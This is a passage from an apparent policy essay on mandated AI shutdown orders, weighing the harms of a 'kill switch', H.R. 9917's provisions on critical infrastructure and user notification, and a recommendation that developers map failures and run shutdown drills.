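Its customers could lose more. How much harm a shutdown does depends on what relies on the model and whether a replacement is ready, so the Washington Examiner opinion piece *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) is too sweeping when it argues that such a switch would bring about the disaster it is meant to prevent. Anthropic's users lost Fable 5 for more than two weeks without a catastrophe, although some businesses complained. But hospitals and utilities may come to depend on these systems much more heavily. H.R. 9917 directs the Secretary to consider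 the risk to critical infrastructure when writing the rules, and requires the company to notify users after it receives an order. Bureau of AI goes further, recommending that companies record what would fail if each system stopped and then run live drills where they can. The Act does not require drills, so a developer's first full test of its shutdown could come during a real emergency.
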